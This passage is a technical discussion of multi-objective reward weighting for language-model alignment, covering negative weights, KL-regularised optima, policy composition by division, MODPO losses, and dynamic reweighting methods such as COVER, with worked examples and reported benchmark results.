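If training reached the exact optimum, a fixed weight equal to the final multiplier would do as well as Safe RLHF, yet none of the seven fixed weights that Dai and colleagues tried matched it. The best weight may lie between the ones they tried, which jump from 2 to 5. A changing weight may also lead training along a better path than a fixed one. Their experiment doesn't distinguish these explanations.

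### Where the reply fails

The reply covers rules that depend on a policy's average rewards, but not rules that apply to each response separately. Suppose the reference policy gives the balanced response, the lopsided response and the needless refusal a probability of 1/3 each. With $\beta = 1$, the log-sigmoid sum raises the balanced response to 48% and lowers the others to 26% each. Under any weighted sum of the raw rewards, the balanced response's probability is the geometric mean of the other two, so it cannot exceed 1/3.

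A policy that alternates between the lopsided response and the needless refusal has the same average rewards as one that always gives the balanced response. Safe RLHF, MaxMin-RLHF and Projection Optimization all work with averages, so apart from the KL penalty they also rate the two policies equally. A developer who cares about each response needs a rule that applies to each one rather than to the average.

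The log-sigmoid sum is still a weighted sum, but of transformed rewards, so the product form and the other results for weighted sums apply to those rewards. Defenders of weighted sums can point this out, but they then concede that adding the raw scores was a mistake.

A strict limit on every response is harder to express as a weight. With any finite weight, the tilted policy still gives a forbidden response some probability. A very large weight makes that probability negligible, but it also penalises small differences among acceptable responses. With a weight of −5 on verbosity, a response with a verbosity of 0.5 would lose 2.5 points, more than the whole range of the helpfulness scores.

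The reply also depends on the convexity result's assumption that the policy can be any distribution. If a real language model can reach good trade-offs that no choice of weights would produce, a constraint can describe them, but multiplier-based methods may still miss them because they train on a weighted sum at every step.

Little evidence so far shows how much the choice of rule matters in practice. Williams trained GPT-2-medium with seven rules that combine the scores of each response, including a weighted sum, the minimum, a soft minimum and the geometric mean. GPT-4-Turbo's judgments showed no differences between the rules beyond noise. The test used a small model and ordinary assistant prompts, and measured overall preference. It would miss the effect that a rule designed to prevent rare but serious failures on one quality could have.

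## What negative weights do to the KL-regularised optimum

Giving a reward a negative weight does not stop the KL-regularised objective from having a best policy. The derivation of the tilted policy never used the sign of the reward. It needed only a finite, positive normaliser,

$$Z_w(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r_w(x,y)/\beta}.$$

If there are finitely many responses and all scores are finite, the normaliser meets this condition, so any real weights give exactly one optimum. This covers every language model with a fixed vocabulary and a maximum response length.

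The table shows the optimum in the running example for three weights on verbosity, with a weight of 1 on helpfulness and $\beta = 1$.

| Verbosity weight | A | B | C | Helpfulness | Verbosity | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.256 | 0.697 | 0.047 | 1.649 | 1.393 | 0.204 |
| −0.5 | 0.458 | 0.458 | 0.084 | 1.374 | 0.916 | 0.051 |
| −1 | 0.644 | 0.237 | 0.119 | 1.119 | 0.474 | 0.121 |

Response C, the useless one, gains probability as the verbosity weight falls. A and C both have a verbosity of 0, so the probability B loses goes to them in a fixed ratio of about 5.4 to 1. A negative weight on verbosity moves the policy away from long answers, but the other rewards and the reference policy determine which short answers replace them.

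### When the normaliser is finite

Kang proves that if rewards are bounded, then even with infinitely many responses the tilted policy exists, is unique, and gives zero probability only to responses that have zero probability under the reference policy. If every component reward lies between $-B$ and $B$, the weighted sum lies between $-B\sum_i |w_i|$ and $B\sum_i |w_i|$, so the result holds for signed weights too.

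Unbounded rewards can make the normaliser infinite, and the sign of the weight then matters. Suppose the reference policy ends its answer after each token with a probability of 1%, there is no length limit, and the reward is the number of tokens. The normaliser is

$$Z = \sum_{n \ge 1} 0.01 \times 0.99^{\,n-1}\, e^{wn/\beta},$$

which is finite only if $w/\beta$ is below about 0.01. With a weight of 0.02 and $\beta = 1$, the gain from each extra token outweighs its KL cost, and no policy is optimal. Every negative weight is safe here, because length cannot fall below one token.

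A fluency reward equal to $\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ has the opposite problem of having no lower limit, since responses can be arbitrarily unlikely. With a weight of −1 and $\beta = 1$, the tilt multiplies each response's reference probability by its inverse, so every product is 1 and the sum over infinitely many responses is infinite. A maximum length makes the sum finite, but the exact optimum is then a useless policy that is uniform over all possible token strings, nearly all of which are gibberish.

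The normaliser $Z_w$ is finite if every reward with a positive weight has an upper limit and every reward with a negative weight has a lower limit, because the combined reward then has an upper limit. This condition is sufficient but not necessary. For example, $Z_w$ can be finite when length, which has no upper limit, has a small positive weight.

### How often the KL penalty counts

There are two ways to write the objective for several rewards. *Many Preferences, Few Policies* weights the rewards and subtracts one penalty from the total. Kurennoy, Yarullin and Reid (2026), in *Metropolis–Hastings Dominates Importance Resampling for Policy Composition*, instead add up whole objectives, each with its own penalty. Writing $W = \sum_i w_i$, their sum is

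$$\sum_i w_i J_i(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[r_w] - \beta W\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

Both works use simplex weights, so $W = 1$ and the two forms agree, but with signed weights the forms can differ greatly. The next table gives the optimal probabilities of A, B and C under each form, again with $\beta = 1$.

| Weights (helpfulness, verbosity) | $W$ | One KL penalty | Sum of whole objectives |
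|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5, −0.5 | 1 | 0.362, 0.597, 0.040 | 0.362, 0.597, 0.040 |
| 1, −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.458, 0.458, 0.084 | 0.484, 0.484, 0.033 |
| 1, −1 | 0 | 0.644, 0.237, 0.119 | always A |
| 0.2, −1.2 | −1 | 0.658, 0.073, 0.269 | always C |

When $W$ is positive, summing whole objectives only changes the strength of the penalty, from $\beta$ to $\beta W$. When $W$ is zero, the penalty disappears and the policy always gives the response with the highest combined score.

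When $W$ is negative, the objective rewards distance from the reference policy. It is then convex in the policy's probabilities, so some policy that always gives the same response is optimal. In the last row, the combined scores are 0.2, −2 and 0, so A scores highest. But always answering C has a KL divergence of 1.609 from the reference, compared with 0.916 for always answering A. Adding the divergence to the score gives 1.609 for C and 1.116 for A, so always answering C is optimal.

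In a real language model, the effect would be very large. A string of 100 tokens, each with a reference probability of one in 100,000, has a log-probability of about −1,151. With $\beta = 1$ and $W = -1$, always producing that string would score about 1,151 points, far more than the typical reward-model score for a good answer.

Developers could introduce this error by subtracting the KL penalty from each reward before weighting it, which makes no difference with simplex weights. Negative weights do no harm as long as the sum of all the weights is positive. Subtracting a single penalty after weighting the rewards avoids the problem for any weights.

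### The front that the optimum belongs to

When the weights lie on the simplex (non-negative and summing to one), the optimal policy is on the Pareto front for maximising every reward. Making a weight negative puts the optimum on a different Pareto front, where lower values of that reward are better.

With weights of 1 and −0.5, the policy maximises helpfulness plus half of brevity minus the KL divergence. Helpfulness, brevity and closeness to the reference all have positive weights in this sum, so no other policy can do better on one of them without doing worse on another.

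The same signed policy is a poor choice for a developer who wants more verbosity. Training on helpfulness alone with $\beta = 2.5$ gives a helpfulness of 1.409, a verbosity of 1.055 and a KL divergence of 0.041. The signed policy has lower helpfulness (1.374), lower verbosity (0.916) and a higher KL divergence (0.051). Every negative weight gives a policy that is worse in this way, unless the rewards overlap so completely that some non-negative weights, perhaps with another $\beta$, give the same policy.

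The result holds for any reward. A negative weight on harmlessness gives a policy that is Pareto-optimal for maximising helpfulness and harm, and the optimisation works the same way as with a negative weight on verbosity. Anyone who cites Pareto optimality in support of a signed weighting also has to justify why each reward should be raised or lowered.

### Covariance between the rewards

A negative weight on one reward can also lower another reward that has a positive weight. To see when, follow the tilted policy as the KL penalty weakens. Let $t = 1/\beta$ and

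$$\pi_t(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{t\, r_w(x,y)}}{Z_t(x)}.$$

Taking the logarithm and differentiating gives

$$\frac{d}{dt} \log \pi_t(y \mid x) = r_w(x,y) - \mathbb{E}_t[r_w],$$

so a response gains probability when its combined score is above the current average. Multiplying by $\pi_t(y \mid x)\, r_i(x,y)$ and summing over responses gives the change in expected reward $i$:

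$$\frac{d}{dt}\, \mathbb{E}_t[r_i] = \mathrm{Cov}_t(r_i, r_w) = w_i\, \mathrm{Var}_t(r_i) + \sum_{j \neq i} w_j\, \mathrm{Cov}_t(r_i, r_j).$$

*Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (Lu and Jiang, 2026) states this law for a single small training step, averaged over prompts. It assumes that $r_i$ is bounded and that $e^{\eta r_w}$ has a finite average under the current policy for every $\eta$ close to zero, positive or negative.

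As the KL penalty weakens, the expected weighted sum never falls, because its derivative with respect to the inverse of the penalty coefficient is the variance of the sum. The expected value of an individual reward can still fall. A positively weighted reward pulls down any reward that correlates negatively with it, while a negatively weighted one pulls down any that correlates positively with it. Subtracting a verbosity reward therefore pulls helpfulness down when the two are positively correlated.

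Under the reference policy in the example, helpfulness has a variance of 0.56 and a covariance of 0.64 with verbosity. With a weight of 1 on helpfulness and $w$ on verbosity, helpfulness starts to change at a rate of $0.56 + 0.64w$. This rate is zero at $w = -0.875$ and −0.08 at $w = -1$. With $w = -1$ and $\beta = 1$, training lowers helpfulness from 1.2 under the reference policy to 1.119, even though helpfulness has a positive weight.

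The threshold of −0.875 applies only to the start of the path. At $w = -0.85$, helpfulness rises at first but ends at 1.186 when $\beta$ reaches 1. The table gives the verbosity weight at which the optimal policy is exactly as helpful as the reference. A weight more negative than that makes the policy less helpful than the reference.

| $\beta$ | Verbosity weight that leaves helpfulness at 1.2 |
|---|---|
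| very large | −0.875 |
| 1 | −0.82 |
| 0.5 | −0.76 |
| 0.1 | −0.57 |
| approaching 0 | −0.5 |

The threshold moves because the policy changes. Early in the tilt, much of the gain in helpfulness comes from avoiding C. Once C is rare, the outcome depends on the choice between A and B, and any weight below −0.5 favours A, the less helpful of the two.

Lu and Jiang work through a similar case with only two responses. If the policy gives the response that is worse for reward $i$ a probability of $p$, the covariance is

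$$p(1-p)\,\big(r_{\text{good}} - r_{\text{bad}}\big)\big(s_{\text{good}} - s_{\text{bad}}\big),$$

where $s$ is the combined score. If the combined score favours the worse response, the covariance stays negative, and every step lowers reward $i$. With more responses its sign can change during training, as it does for $w = -0.85$.

A developer can estimate these covariances before training by sampling responses from the reference policy and scoring them with every reward model. The same formula predicts what happens to qualities with a weight of zero. For example, if short answers to medical questions tend to omit warnings, a penalty on length would reduce warnings even though no reward measures them. The estimate applies only to the first steps of training, so the developer needs to repeat it as the policy changes.

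### Dividing by a trained policy

Developers can also apply signed weights to trained policies. The product form gives an optimum proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\, \pi_{\text{help}} / \pi_{\text{verb}}$ for weights of 1 and −1. This reproduces the probabilities 0.644, 0.237 and 0.119 when the policies are exact, but division makes some errors much worse when they are approximate.

Suppose the trained verbosity policy gives C a probability of 0.001 instead of 0.056, and A and B share the difference in proportion to their probabilities. The verbosity policy looks almost unchanged because it rarely produced C anyway. But the composed policy gives C a probability of 0.89, because the denominator for C is 56 times too small, which makes C look like a response that the verbosity policy strongly avoids.

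Averaging the same two policies geometrically, with weights of 0.5 each, gives C a probability of 0.007 instead of 0.052. The error is still there, but it only makes a rare response rarer. *Generalized Product of Experts for Automatic and Principled Fusion* (Cao and Fleet, 2014) describes this property of products of probability models as a "veto": one model that gives an outcome a low probability can keep it out of the result. The paper restricts the exponents to non-negative values. With a negative exponent, a low probability promotes the outcome instead, and this effect has no upper limit because a probability can be arbitrarily close to zero.

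Truncated sampling can make the denominator zero. Top-k sampling keeps only the $k$ most likely tokens and sets the probabilities of the rest to zero. If the developer truncates the verbosity policy before dividing, any token that it drops but the other policies keep gets an infinite ratio. Kurennoy and colleagues assume that all their policies allow the same tokens, and this assumption matters even more for signed composition. Truncating after the division, or truncating only the policies with positive exponents, avoids dividing by these zeros.

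The normaliser shows how far this can go. Take two policies $p$ and $q$ with weights $1+a$ and $-a$, where $a > 0$. The weights sum to one, so the reference policy drops out, and the normaliser is

$$\sum_y p(y)^{1+a}\, q(y)^{-a} = \exp\big(a\, D_{1+a}(p \,\|\, q)\big), \qquad D_\alpha(p \,\|\, q) = \frac{1}{\alpha - 1} \log \sum_y p(y)^\alpha\, q(y)^{1-\alpha}.$$

$D_\alpha$ is the Rényi divergence, a generalisation of the KL divergence that gives more weight to large probability ratios as $\alpha$ grows. The divergence is never negative, so this normaliser is at least 1. The normaliser has no general upper bound. For simplex weights, Kurennoy and colleagues show that it is at most 1.

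With weights of 2 and −1 on the helpfulness and verbosity policies, the normaliser is 1.21. It rises to 3.32 if the verbosity policy gives C a probability of 0.001, and to about 2,200, almost all of it from C, if that probability is one in a million.

Exact tilted policies cannot do this if their rewards lie between $-B$ and $B$, because the earlier limit on tilting then keeps the divergence to at most $4B/\beta$. Trained policies may exceed this bound, especially on responses that are rarely sampled during training.

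#### Evidence from systems that divide

Image generation offers a concrete case of an invalid product. Diffusion models turn noise into an image in many small steps, each of which samples from a Gaussian distribution. Manujith, Teoh and colleagues (2026), in *DeRaDiff*, combine a reference model and a trained model at every step, with exponents $1-\lambda$ and $\lambda$, to imitate training with a penalty strength of $\beta/\lambda$. If the two Gaussians have variances $\sigma_1^2$ and $\sigma_2^2$, the combined variance satisfies

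$$\frac{1}{\sigma_{\text{new}}^2} = \frac{1-\lambda}{\sigma_1^2} + \frac{\lambda}{\sigma_2^2}.$$

For $\lambda$ above 1, the reference has a negative exponent. With variances of 1 and 1.5, the right-hand side is 0.33 at $\lambda = 2$ but −0.33 at $\lambda = 4$. When it is negative, the product grows without limit away from the centre, so it cannot be normalised into a probability distribution.

Manujith and colleagues report that the method still works for moderate values of $\lambda$ above 1, but that image quality deteriorates at larger values. They compare this deterioration to the effect of training with too weak a penalty. Their main theorem assumes that the two models have equal variances, so the combined variance is always positive. The poor images may therefore result from over-optimisation rather than an invalid Gaussian.

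In *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias*, Merchant and Levy (2025) use division to remove knowledge from a large language model $P$. They train one small model, $p$, on text to forget and another, $q$, on text to retain, then sample each token from a distribution proportional to $P\,(q/p)^\alpha$. In a test with Gemma models of 27 and 4 billion parameters, this significantly reduced the large model's recall of company mergers, with almost no loss on a general knowledge benchmark.

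The method depends on the two small models making the same predictions about everything except the material to forget. Merchant and Levy warn that if only one of them follows the large model's answer format, the differences do not cancel and the output can become unstable. They also tested a rule without division, which bans the $k$ tokens that $p$ favours most over $q$, and it reduced recall too. Because this rule can only remove tokens, a mistaken estimate cannot give a token an enormous ratio.

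Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*, build division into training. Their method, PRISM, trains a "positive" policy $\pi_k^+$ for each reward and one "negative" policy $\pi^-$ that learns to produce failures of any kind. The final policy is

$$\pi \;\propto\; \frac{\prod_k (\pi_k^+)^{\alpha_k}}{(\pi^-)^\gamma}, \qquad \sum_k \alpha_k - \gamma = 1.$$

They derive it from an objective with a single KL term, and the condition on the exponents means the reference policy does not appear in the product. All the policies share one language model, and each has its own trained prefix, a short set of learned vectors added to the input. Training the negative policy to fail updates only its prefix and leaves the shared model unchanged.

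The failure score rises when a reward is low, so dividing by the negative policy supports the same goals as the positive policies. The negative exponent here therefore doesn't penalise any of the original rewards. PRISM is evidence that training can work with this division, but it doesn't show what happens when a developer wants less of a reward.

On two science question benchmarks, PRISM had the highest overall score for three small models. Its lead over the best alternative was 17.8 points for DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, 8.0 for Qwen2.5-1.5B and 0.6 for Qwen2.5-3B. The 8.0 seems too high because one of PRISM's averages uses a different formula from the other rows, and with the usual formula the lead is about 2.6 points. Much of the largest gain came from better compliance with the required answer format, which rose from 26% to 81% on the harder benchmark, while accuracy rose from 28% to 33%. The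 alternatives also lacked a separate policy for each reward, so these comparisons don't isolate the benefit of division.

### Large weights of opposite sign

The weights $1+a$ and $-a$ sum to one however large $a$ is, but their absolute values sum to $1+2a$, which is 21 when $a = 10$. The earlier bound on reward errors grows in proportion to this sum of absolute values. If each reward model is off by at most 0.1, the combined reward could be off by as much as 2.1, and with $\beta = 1$ the optimal log-probabilities could be off by as much as 4.2.

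That is a worst case, since subtraction can also cancel errors. Two reward models that start from the same language model may both overrate confident answers, and the difference between their scores would then be free of that bias. If both models have error variance $s^2$ and their errors have correlation $\rho$, the difference, with weights of 1 and −1, has error variance $2s^2(1-\rho)$.

But subtraction also cancels the signal that the rewards share. Under the reference policy, helpfulness has a variance of 0.56, while helpfulness minus verbosity has a variance of 0.24. If the errors are independent, the ratio of signal variance to error variance falls from $0.56/s^2$ to $0.12/s^2$, a drop of almost 80%. Subtraction raises this ratio only if the correlation between the errors exceeds about 0.79.

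Large total weights can cause the same problem when every weight is positive. Cao and Fleet combined 512 small statistical models, each trained on 256 data points, by multiplying their predictions. In the plain product, every model had an exponent of 1, so the exponents summed to 512. Their improved version set each model's exponent according to its reliability and made the exponents sum to 1. On the SARCOS dataset, with randomly chosen training points, this reduced the standardised negative log-probability of the correct values (lower is better) from 205 to −1.4. The plain product had been far too confident in wrong predictions. Both changes to the exponents could have helped, so the test doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the smaller sum.

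### Negative weights when learning from comparisons

For a reward that comes from comparisons, a negative weight amounts to reversing the labels. If the developer swaps the preferred and rejected responses in every pair, the Bradley-Terry probability of preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ becomes

$$1 - \sigma\big(r(y_1) - r(y_2)\big) = \sigma\big(r(y_2) - r(y_1)\big),$$

which is the Bradley-Terry model for the reward $-r$. A reward model with a linear final layer can flip the sign of all its scores, so the best fit to the reversed data is the negative of the best fit to the original data, up to a constant for each prompt. Training with a weight of −0.5 on verbosity is then the same as training with a weight of 0.5 on a brevity model fitted to the reversed labels.

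Reversing the labels adds no information, so if raters never saw very short answers, the brevity model has to extrapolate to them, just as the verbosity model does. Making a reward model's weight negative draws the policy towards responses that the model underrates, rather than the ones it overrates as a positive weight would.

#### The MODPO loss

The same equivalence appears in multi-objective direct preference optimization (MODPO), the method that Zhou and colleagues propose for training on several rewards without reinforcement learning. It uses comparisons for one reward, $r_k$, and already fitted models for the others. Let $\ell(y)$ be the log-ratio of the policy being trained. At the optimum for the weighted sum,

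$$\sum_i w_i\, r_i(x,y) = \beta\, \ell(y) + \beta \log Z_w(x).$$

Solving for the reward with comparison data gives

$$r_k(x,y) = \frac{1}{w_k} \Big( \beta\, \ell(y) + \beta \log Z_w(x) - \sum_{j \neq k} w_j\, r_j(x,y) \Big).$$

Bradley-Terry needs only the difference between two responses to the same prompt, so $\log Z_w$ cancels. Writing $\Delta$ for the value at the preferred response minus the value at the rejected one, the loss is

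$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[ \log \sigma\!\left( \frac{1}{w_k} \Big( \beta\, \Delta \ell - \sum_{j \neq k} w_j\, \Delta r_j \Big) \right) \right].$$

This is the DPO loss with a rescaling and an extra margin for the other rewards, and implementing it adds two lines of code to DPO. In the experiments of Zhou and colleagues, it matched or outperformed reinforcement learning on the weighted sum. For safety training, it took 4.0 GPU hours per model, compared with 13.8 for reinforcement learning. For long-form question answering, it took 9.4 compared with 34.0. All the weights in these experiments were between 0 and 1.

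If $w_k = 0$, the loss divides by zero. The optimal policy no longer depends on $r_k$, so it cannot predict the comparisons. A small weight magnifies errors in the policy's log-ratio gap. With $w_k = 0.01$ and $\beta = 1$, an error of 0.05 in that gap becomes an error of 5 in the predicted reward gap. For the safety task, Zhou and colleagues avoided the zero by using a model they had trained on the other reward alone at an earlier stage. For question answering, their smallest weight in the two-reward experiments was 0.1.

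The loss still works if $w_k$ is negative. Dividing by $-|w_k|$ flips the sign of everything inside the sigmoid, and so does swapping the preferred and rejected responses, so the loss is identical to the one with weight $|w_k|$ and reversed labels. Minimising it lowers the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, adjusted by the margin.

The running example confirms this. Suppose the weights are 1 on helpfulness and −0.5 on verbosity, and raters comparing verbosity choose B as wordier than A. The optimal policy has equal log-ratios for A and B, so $\Delta \ell = 0$, and the helpfulness margin is 1. The expression inside the sigmoid is $(0 - 1)/(-0.5) = 2$, which is the difference in verbosity.

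A variant avoids dividing by the weight of any real reward. Zhou and colleagues suggest labelling pairs of responses at random and treating these labels as comparisons for an extra reward with a weight of 1. Random labels correspond to a constant reward, so the extra term doesn't affect the optimum. All the real rewards move into the margin:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{random}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[ \log \sigma\big( \beta\, \Delta \ell - \Delta r_w \big) \big].$$

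The weights in this form can be positive, negative or zero. Zhou and colleagues used it for three rule-based rewards with non-negative weights, so support for using it with negative weights comes only from the derivation.

The margin reward can reintroduce the division problem. In the safety task, this reward was $\beta$ times the log-ratio of a trained policy, so it had no lower limit as the policy's probability approached zero. With a negative weight, a response whose probability was underestimated would get a large bonus. A separate reward model that outputs a score avoids this, because the developer can clip the score. Zhou and colleagues compared both kinds of margin reward and found similar performance, though only with non-negative weights.

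### Safeguards

Four precautions follow from these results. Researchers have used two of them in methods with signed weights, but without testing them separately.

| Safeguard | What it prevents | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| One explicit KL term, subtracted after weighting | A penalty that vanishes or rewards departure | Part of the objectives in PRISM and in Moskovitz and colleagues' constrained method; not tested separately |
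| A limit on the sum of absolute weights | Magnified reward errors | Moskovitz and colleagues limited each multiplier to between −1 and 1; the limit on the sum is only derived |
| Clipping every reward on both sides | Extreme scores that dominate the sum | Only derived for signed weights |
| A minimum probability in any denominator | Rare responses that take over after division | Only derived |

The evidence for an explicit KL term is weaker than the table alone suggests. PRISM's theory includes the term, but the losses that Liang and colleagues use in training have no KL penalty and instead limit the size of each update by clipping.

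A negative weight turns very low scores into large bonuses, so rewards should be clipped at both ends, although people usually worry only about scores that are too high. Suppose a verbosity model whose normal range is 0 to 2 gives a string of gibberish a score of −40. With a weight of −1 and $\beta = 1$, this score multiplies the string's probability by $e^{40}$, or about $2 \times 10^{17}$, before normalisation. Clipping the score to the normal range reduces this factor to 1.

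The log-sigmoid transformation from the previous section doesn't provide this protection. Its output keeps falling as the score falls, so a negative weight turns low scores into an unlimited bonus. To penalise a reward, a developer should flip its sign before applying the transformation, so that the bonus levels off.

For a minimum probability, the developer can mix some of the reference policy into the denominator:

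$$q_\delta(y \mid x) = (1-\delta)\, q(y \mid x) + \delta\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x).$$

The ratio $\pi_{\text{ref}}/q_\delta$ can then never exceed $1/\delta$. With $\delta = 0.1$, the faulty verbosity policy gives C a probability of 0.30 after composition instead of 0.89. This is still well above the correct 0.119, so the floor reduces the error but doesn't remove it. The floor also slightly distorts the result when the verbosity policy is correct, moving the composed probabilities from 0.644, 0.237 and 0.119 to 0.598, 0.292 and 0.110. A larger $\delta$ gives more protection but weakens the subtraction, and at $\delta = 1$ the verbosity policy has no effect.

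## Whether training on a weighted sum reaches the intended trade-off

Whether fixed weights can reach every point on the Pareto front depends on the set of policies. The convexity argument in the second section applies to a set where every point on the front is the optimum for some fixed weights. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, consider a different set, where fixed weights provably miss parts of the front, so they change the weights during training.

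### Which policies the model can represent

The convexity argument assumes that the policy can be any distribution over responses, which keeps the front from curving inward. The opposing argument allows for a front that does curve inward. Maximizing a weighted sum picks the point where a plane, with its slope set by the weights, first touches the set of possible outcomes. If the front has a dent, the plane touches the rim first, so no choice of weights reaches the outcomes inside the dent.

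For example, suppose an answer has two sentences. One reward model gives a point if both are formal, and another gives a point if both are casual. A restricted model makes each sentence formal with probability $p$, independently of the other, so its expected rewards are $p^2$ and $(1-p)^2$. At $p = 0.5$ both are 0.25, and changing $p$ can raise one only by lowering the other. But the weighted sum $w p^2 + (1-w)(1-p)^2$ is convex in $p$ for every $w$, so its maximum is always at $p = 0$ or $p = 1$, and no choice of $w$ selects $p = 0.5$.

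A more flexible model, whose second sentence can depend on its first, could write two formal sentences half the time and two casual ones the other half. This would earn 0.5 on each reward and remove the dent. A KL penalty can also remove it. If the reference policy has $p = 0.5$, then for any $\beta$ above 0.25 the restricted model has a single optimum for each choice of weights, and equal weights give $p = 0.5$. At $\beta = 0.1$, equal weights give two optima near the extremes, at about 0.007 and 0.993.

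A language model is much closer to the flexible model, because each token can depend on all the tokens before it. But a finite network can't produce every distribution, so the convexity argument applies only approximately. Lu and colleagues argue that the mapping from a language model's parameters to its expected rewards is highly non-convex, but that doesn't imply that the front has a dent. A softmax over the responses A, B and C is also non-convex in its parameters, yet it can come arbitrarily close to any distribution over the three. The proof shows what would follow from a dent, but whether a real language model's front has one is an empirical question.

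A developer with two rewards can also get past a dent without changing weights during training, by training two policies with different fixed weights and picking one at random for each prompt. The average rewards then lie on the straight line between the two policies' rewards, which is above any point inside the dent, and the KL divergence is at most the average of the two policies' divergences. However, the developer has to keep two models, and each response still comes from one extreme or the other.

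The larger worry is that training may fail to find the optimum even when suitable weights exist.

### When one objective improves and another declines

Lu and Jiang use the term cross-objective interference for runs in which at least one objective improves while another declines. They count a decline only if the objective falls from its peak by more than the noise and by more than 15% of its range.

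The two-response example from the previous section, in which one response is bad for a particular objective, shows how far such a decline can go. Each update maximises the combined score $s$ with a KL penalty for leaving the current policy. This adds $\eta\,(s_{\text{bad}} - s_{\text{good}})$ to the log-odds of the bad response, where $\eta$ is the step size. If the combined score favours the bad response by 0.5 and $\eta = 1$, the probability of the bad response rises from 20% to 97% after ten updates. The drift continues because the penalty applies to the latest policy instead of a fixed reference. Ten updates are equivalent to tilting the original policy once with $\beta = 0.1$. With a fixed reference and $\beta = 1$, the probability would stop at 29%.

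In this example, the combined score favours the bad response, so training that favours it too is following the chosen weights. Interference alone is therefore not evidence that training failed to optimise the combined score. The developer may have chosen the wrong weights.

Lu and Jiang tested their own method and nine existing ways of combining objectives on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, with rewards for accuracy, clarity and conciseness. They ran all ten methods on three small models, and 19 of the 30 runs showed interference, always with a fall in accuracy. Eighteen of those runs used the two Qwen2.5 models. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, only the plain sum with equal weights caused interference. Accuracy also fell from its peak on two larger models, Qwen2.5-7B-Base and Ministral-8B.

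To check whether the decline came from combining objectives, they also trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base on accuracy alone. Its final accuracy was 0.535, compared with 0.359 when it trained on all three rewards. Accuracy fell from its peak by 0.059 in the accuracy-only run and by 0.141 in the run on the weighted sum. The objectives' gradients mostly did not point in opposite directions, so checking only for conflicting gradients would have missed the problem.

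The conciseness reward makes these results harder to interpret. A response earns it by being shorter than the average of all training responses so far in the same run, so the standard gets stricter as responses get shorter. The combined reward therefore changes during training, but the formula for the tilted policy assumes a fixed reward. When Lu and Jiang trained on conciseness alone, the model ended up writing two tokens per response. A fixed length limit might have caused less interference.

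Another of their experiments tests more directly whether training finds the optimum for the weights it uses. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-IFT with several fixed weightings on IFEval, a benchmark where a program can check whether the model followed the instructions. Helpfulness here is only a word count, capped at 150. The last column averages the three reported scores.

| Training weights (helpfulness, constraint following, conciseness) | Helpfulness | Constraint following | Conciseness | Average |
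|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33, 0.34, 0.33 | 0.715 | 0.693 | 0.904 | 0.77 |
| 0.45, 0.30, 0.25 | 0.954 | 0.626 | 0.923 | 0.83 |
| 0.55, 0.25, 0.20 | 0.993 | 0.612 | 0.957 | 0.85 |

The model trained with nearly equal weights has the lowest equal-weight average. If training had found the optimum for those weights, no other model could have scored higher on that average. The comparison isn't exact, because the standard for conciseness differs between runs and the averages leave out the KL penalty. Still, the results suggest that training with nearly equal weights got stuck well short of the optimum.

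One possible cause is that a policy learns slowly from responses it rarely produces. In a softmax policy, a response's effect on the update is proportional to its current probability, so a very good response with a probability of 0.001 has little effect. Lu and Jiang derive conditions under which the gradient stays large whenever the combined score is well below its maximum, which prevents training from stalling. The conditions are easier to meet when the model already gives the best response a high probability and the gradients from its tokens reinforce one another. This could explain why Qwen3 did better than Qwen2.5, but it remains untested because calculating the quantities involved takes too much compute for modern language models.

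### Raising the weight of an objective that falls behind

Lu and Jiang's method, COVER, raises an objective's weight when training seems to be neglecting it. COVER relies on the covariance between an objective and the combined score, which was used in the previous section to predict whether the objective would rise or fall.

Algorithms such as PPO and GRPO complicate that prediction because they clip their updates. Once a token's probability has moved far enough in the direction the update favours, the token stops contributing to the gradient. Lu and Jiang prove that an objective still improves under clipping if the part of the update that clipping removes is smaller than the improvement there would have been without clipping. In the simple case where each response has its own adjustable parameter, the change in the objective is again a covariance, between the objective's reward and the weight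 that the update gives each response.

COVER keeps a running average $\bar c_m$ of this covariance for each objective $m$ and compares it with a target $c_m^*$:

$$\lambda_m = e^{u_m}, \qquad u_m \leftarrow u_m + \eta_\lambda \max(0,\; c_m^* - \bar c_m).$$

The weight $\lambda_m$ rises while the covariance is below its target and otherwise stays the same.

On MATH-500 with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, COVER raised the accuracy weight at every step because the covariance never reached the target of 0.40. Accuracy's share of the total weight grew from 33% to 74% over the run. Final accuracy rose from 0.358 to 0.435, but conciseness fell from 0.959 to 0.859, so the sum of the two fell slightly. Lu and Jiang describe the result as protecting accuracy while reducing conciseness, not as a Pareto improvement. A larger fixed weight on accuracy might have worked equally well, but Lu and Jiang compared COVER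 with other fixed weights only on IFEval.

On IFEval, they also tested fixed weights set to COVER's averages. Constraint following was 0.676 with the fixed weights and 0.714 with COVER, which they take as a sign that the timing of the weight changes matters. But the fixed weights gave higher helpfulness (0.764 against 0.729).

COVER works best when an objective declines gradually. When Lu and Jiang trained a model to write summaries, COVER could not stop the summaries from shrinking from 44 tokens to about four. Setting a constraint did not reliably give the intended trade-off either. On IFEval, a Lagrangian method, which adjusts its weights to meet a constraint, finished with a conciseness of 0.582 when the constraint required 0.85.

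### Dynamic reward weighting and gradient methods

One of the two methods Lu and colleagues propose keeps the developer's weights but multiplies the combined reward by a number between 0.5 and 2. The number is larger when the latest checkpoint extends the Pareto front. The method measures this by hypervolume, the volume of outcomes that at least one checkpoint dominates.

The multiplier is the same for every reward at a given step, so the relative weights never change, and the method acts more like an adjustable learning rate. It should have almost no effect with GRPO, because standard GRPO divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation, which cancels a common factor. So the reported differences between this method and its GRPO baselines, up to 0.018 in accuracy and 82 tokens in length, are probably mostly noise.

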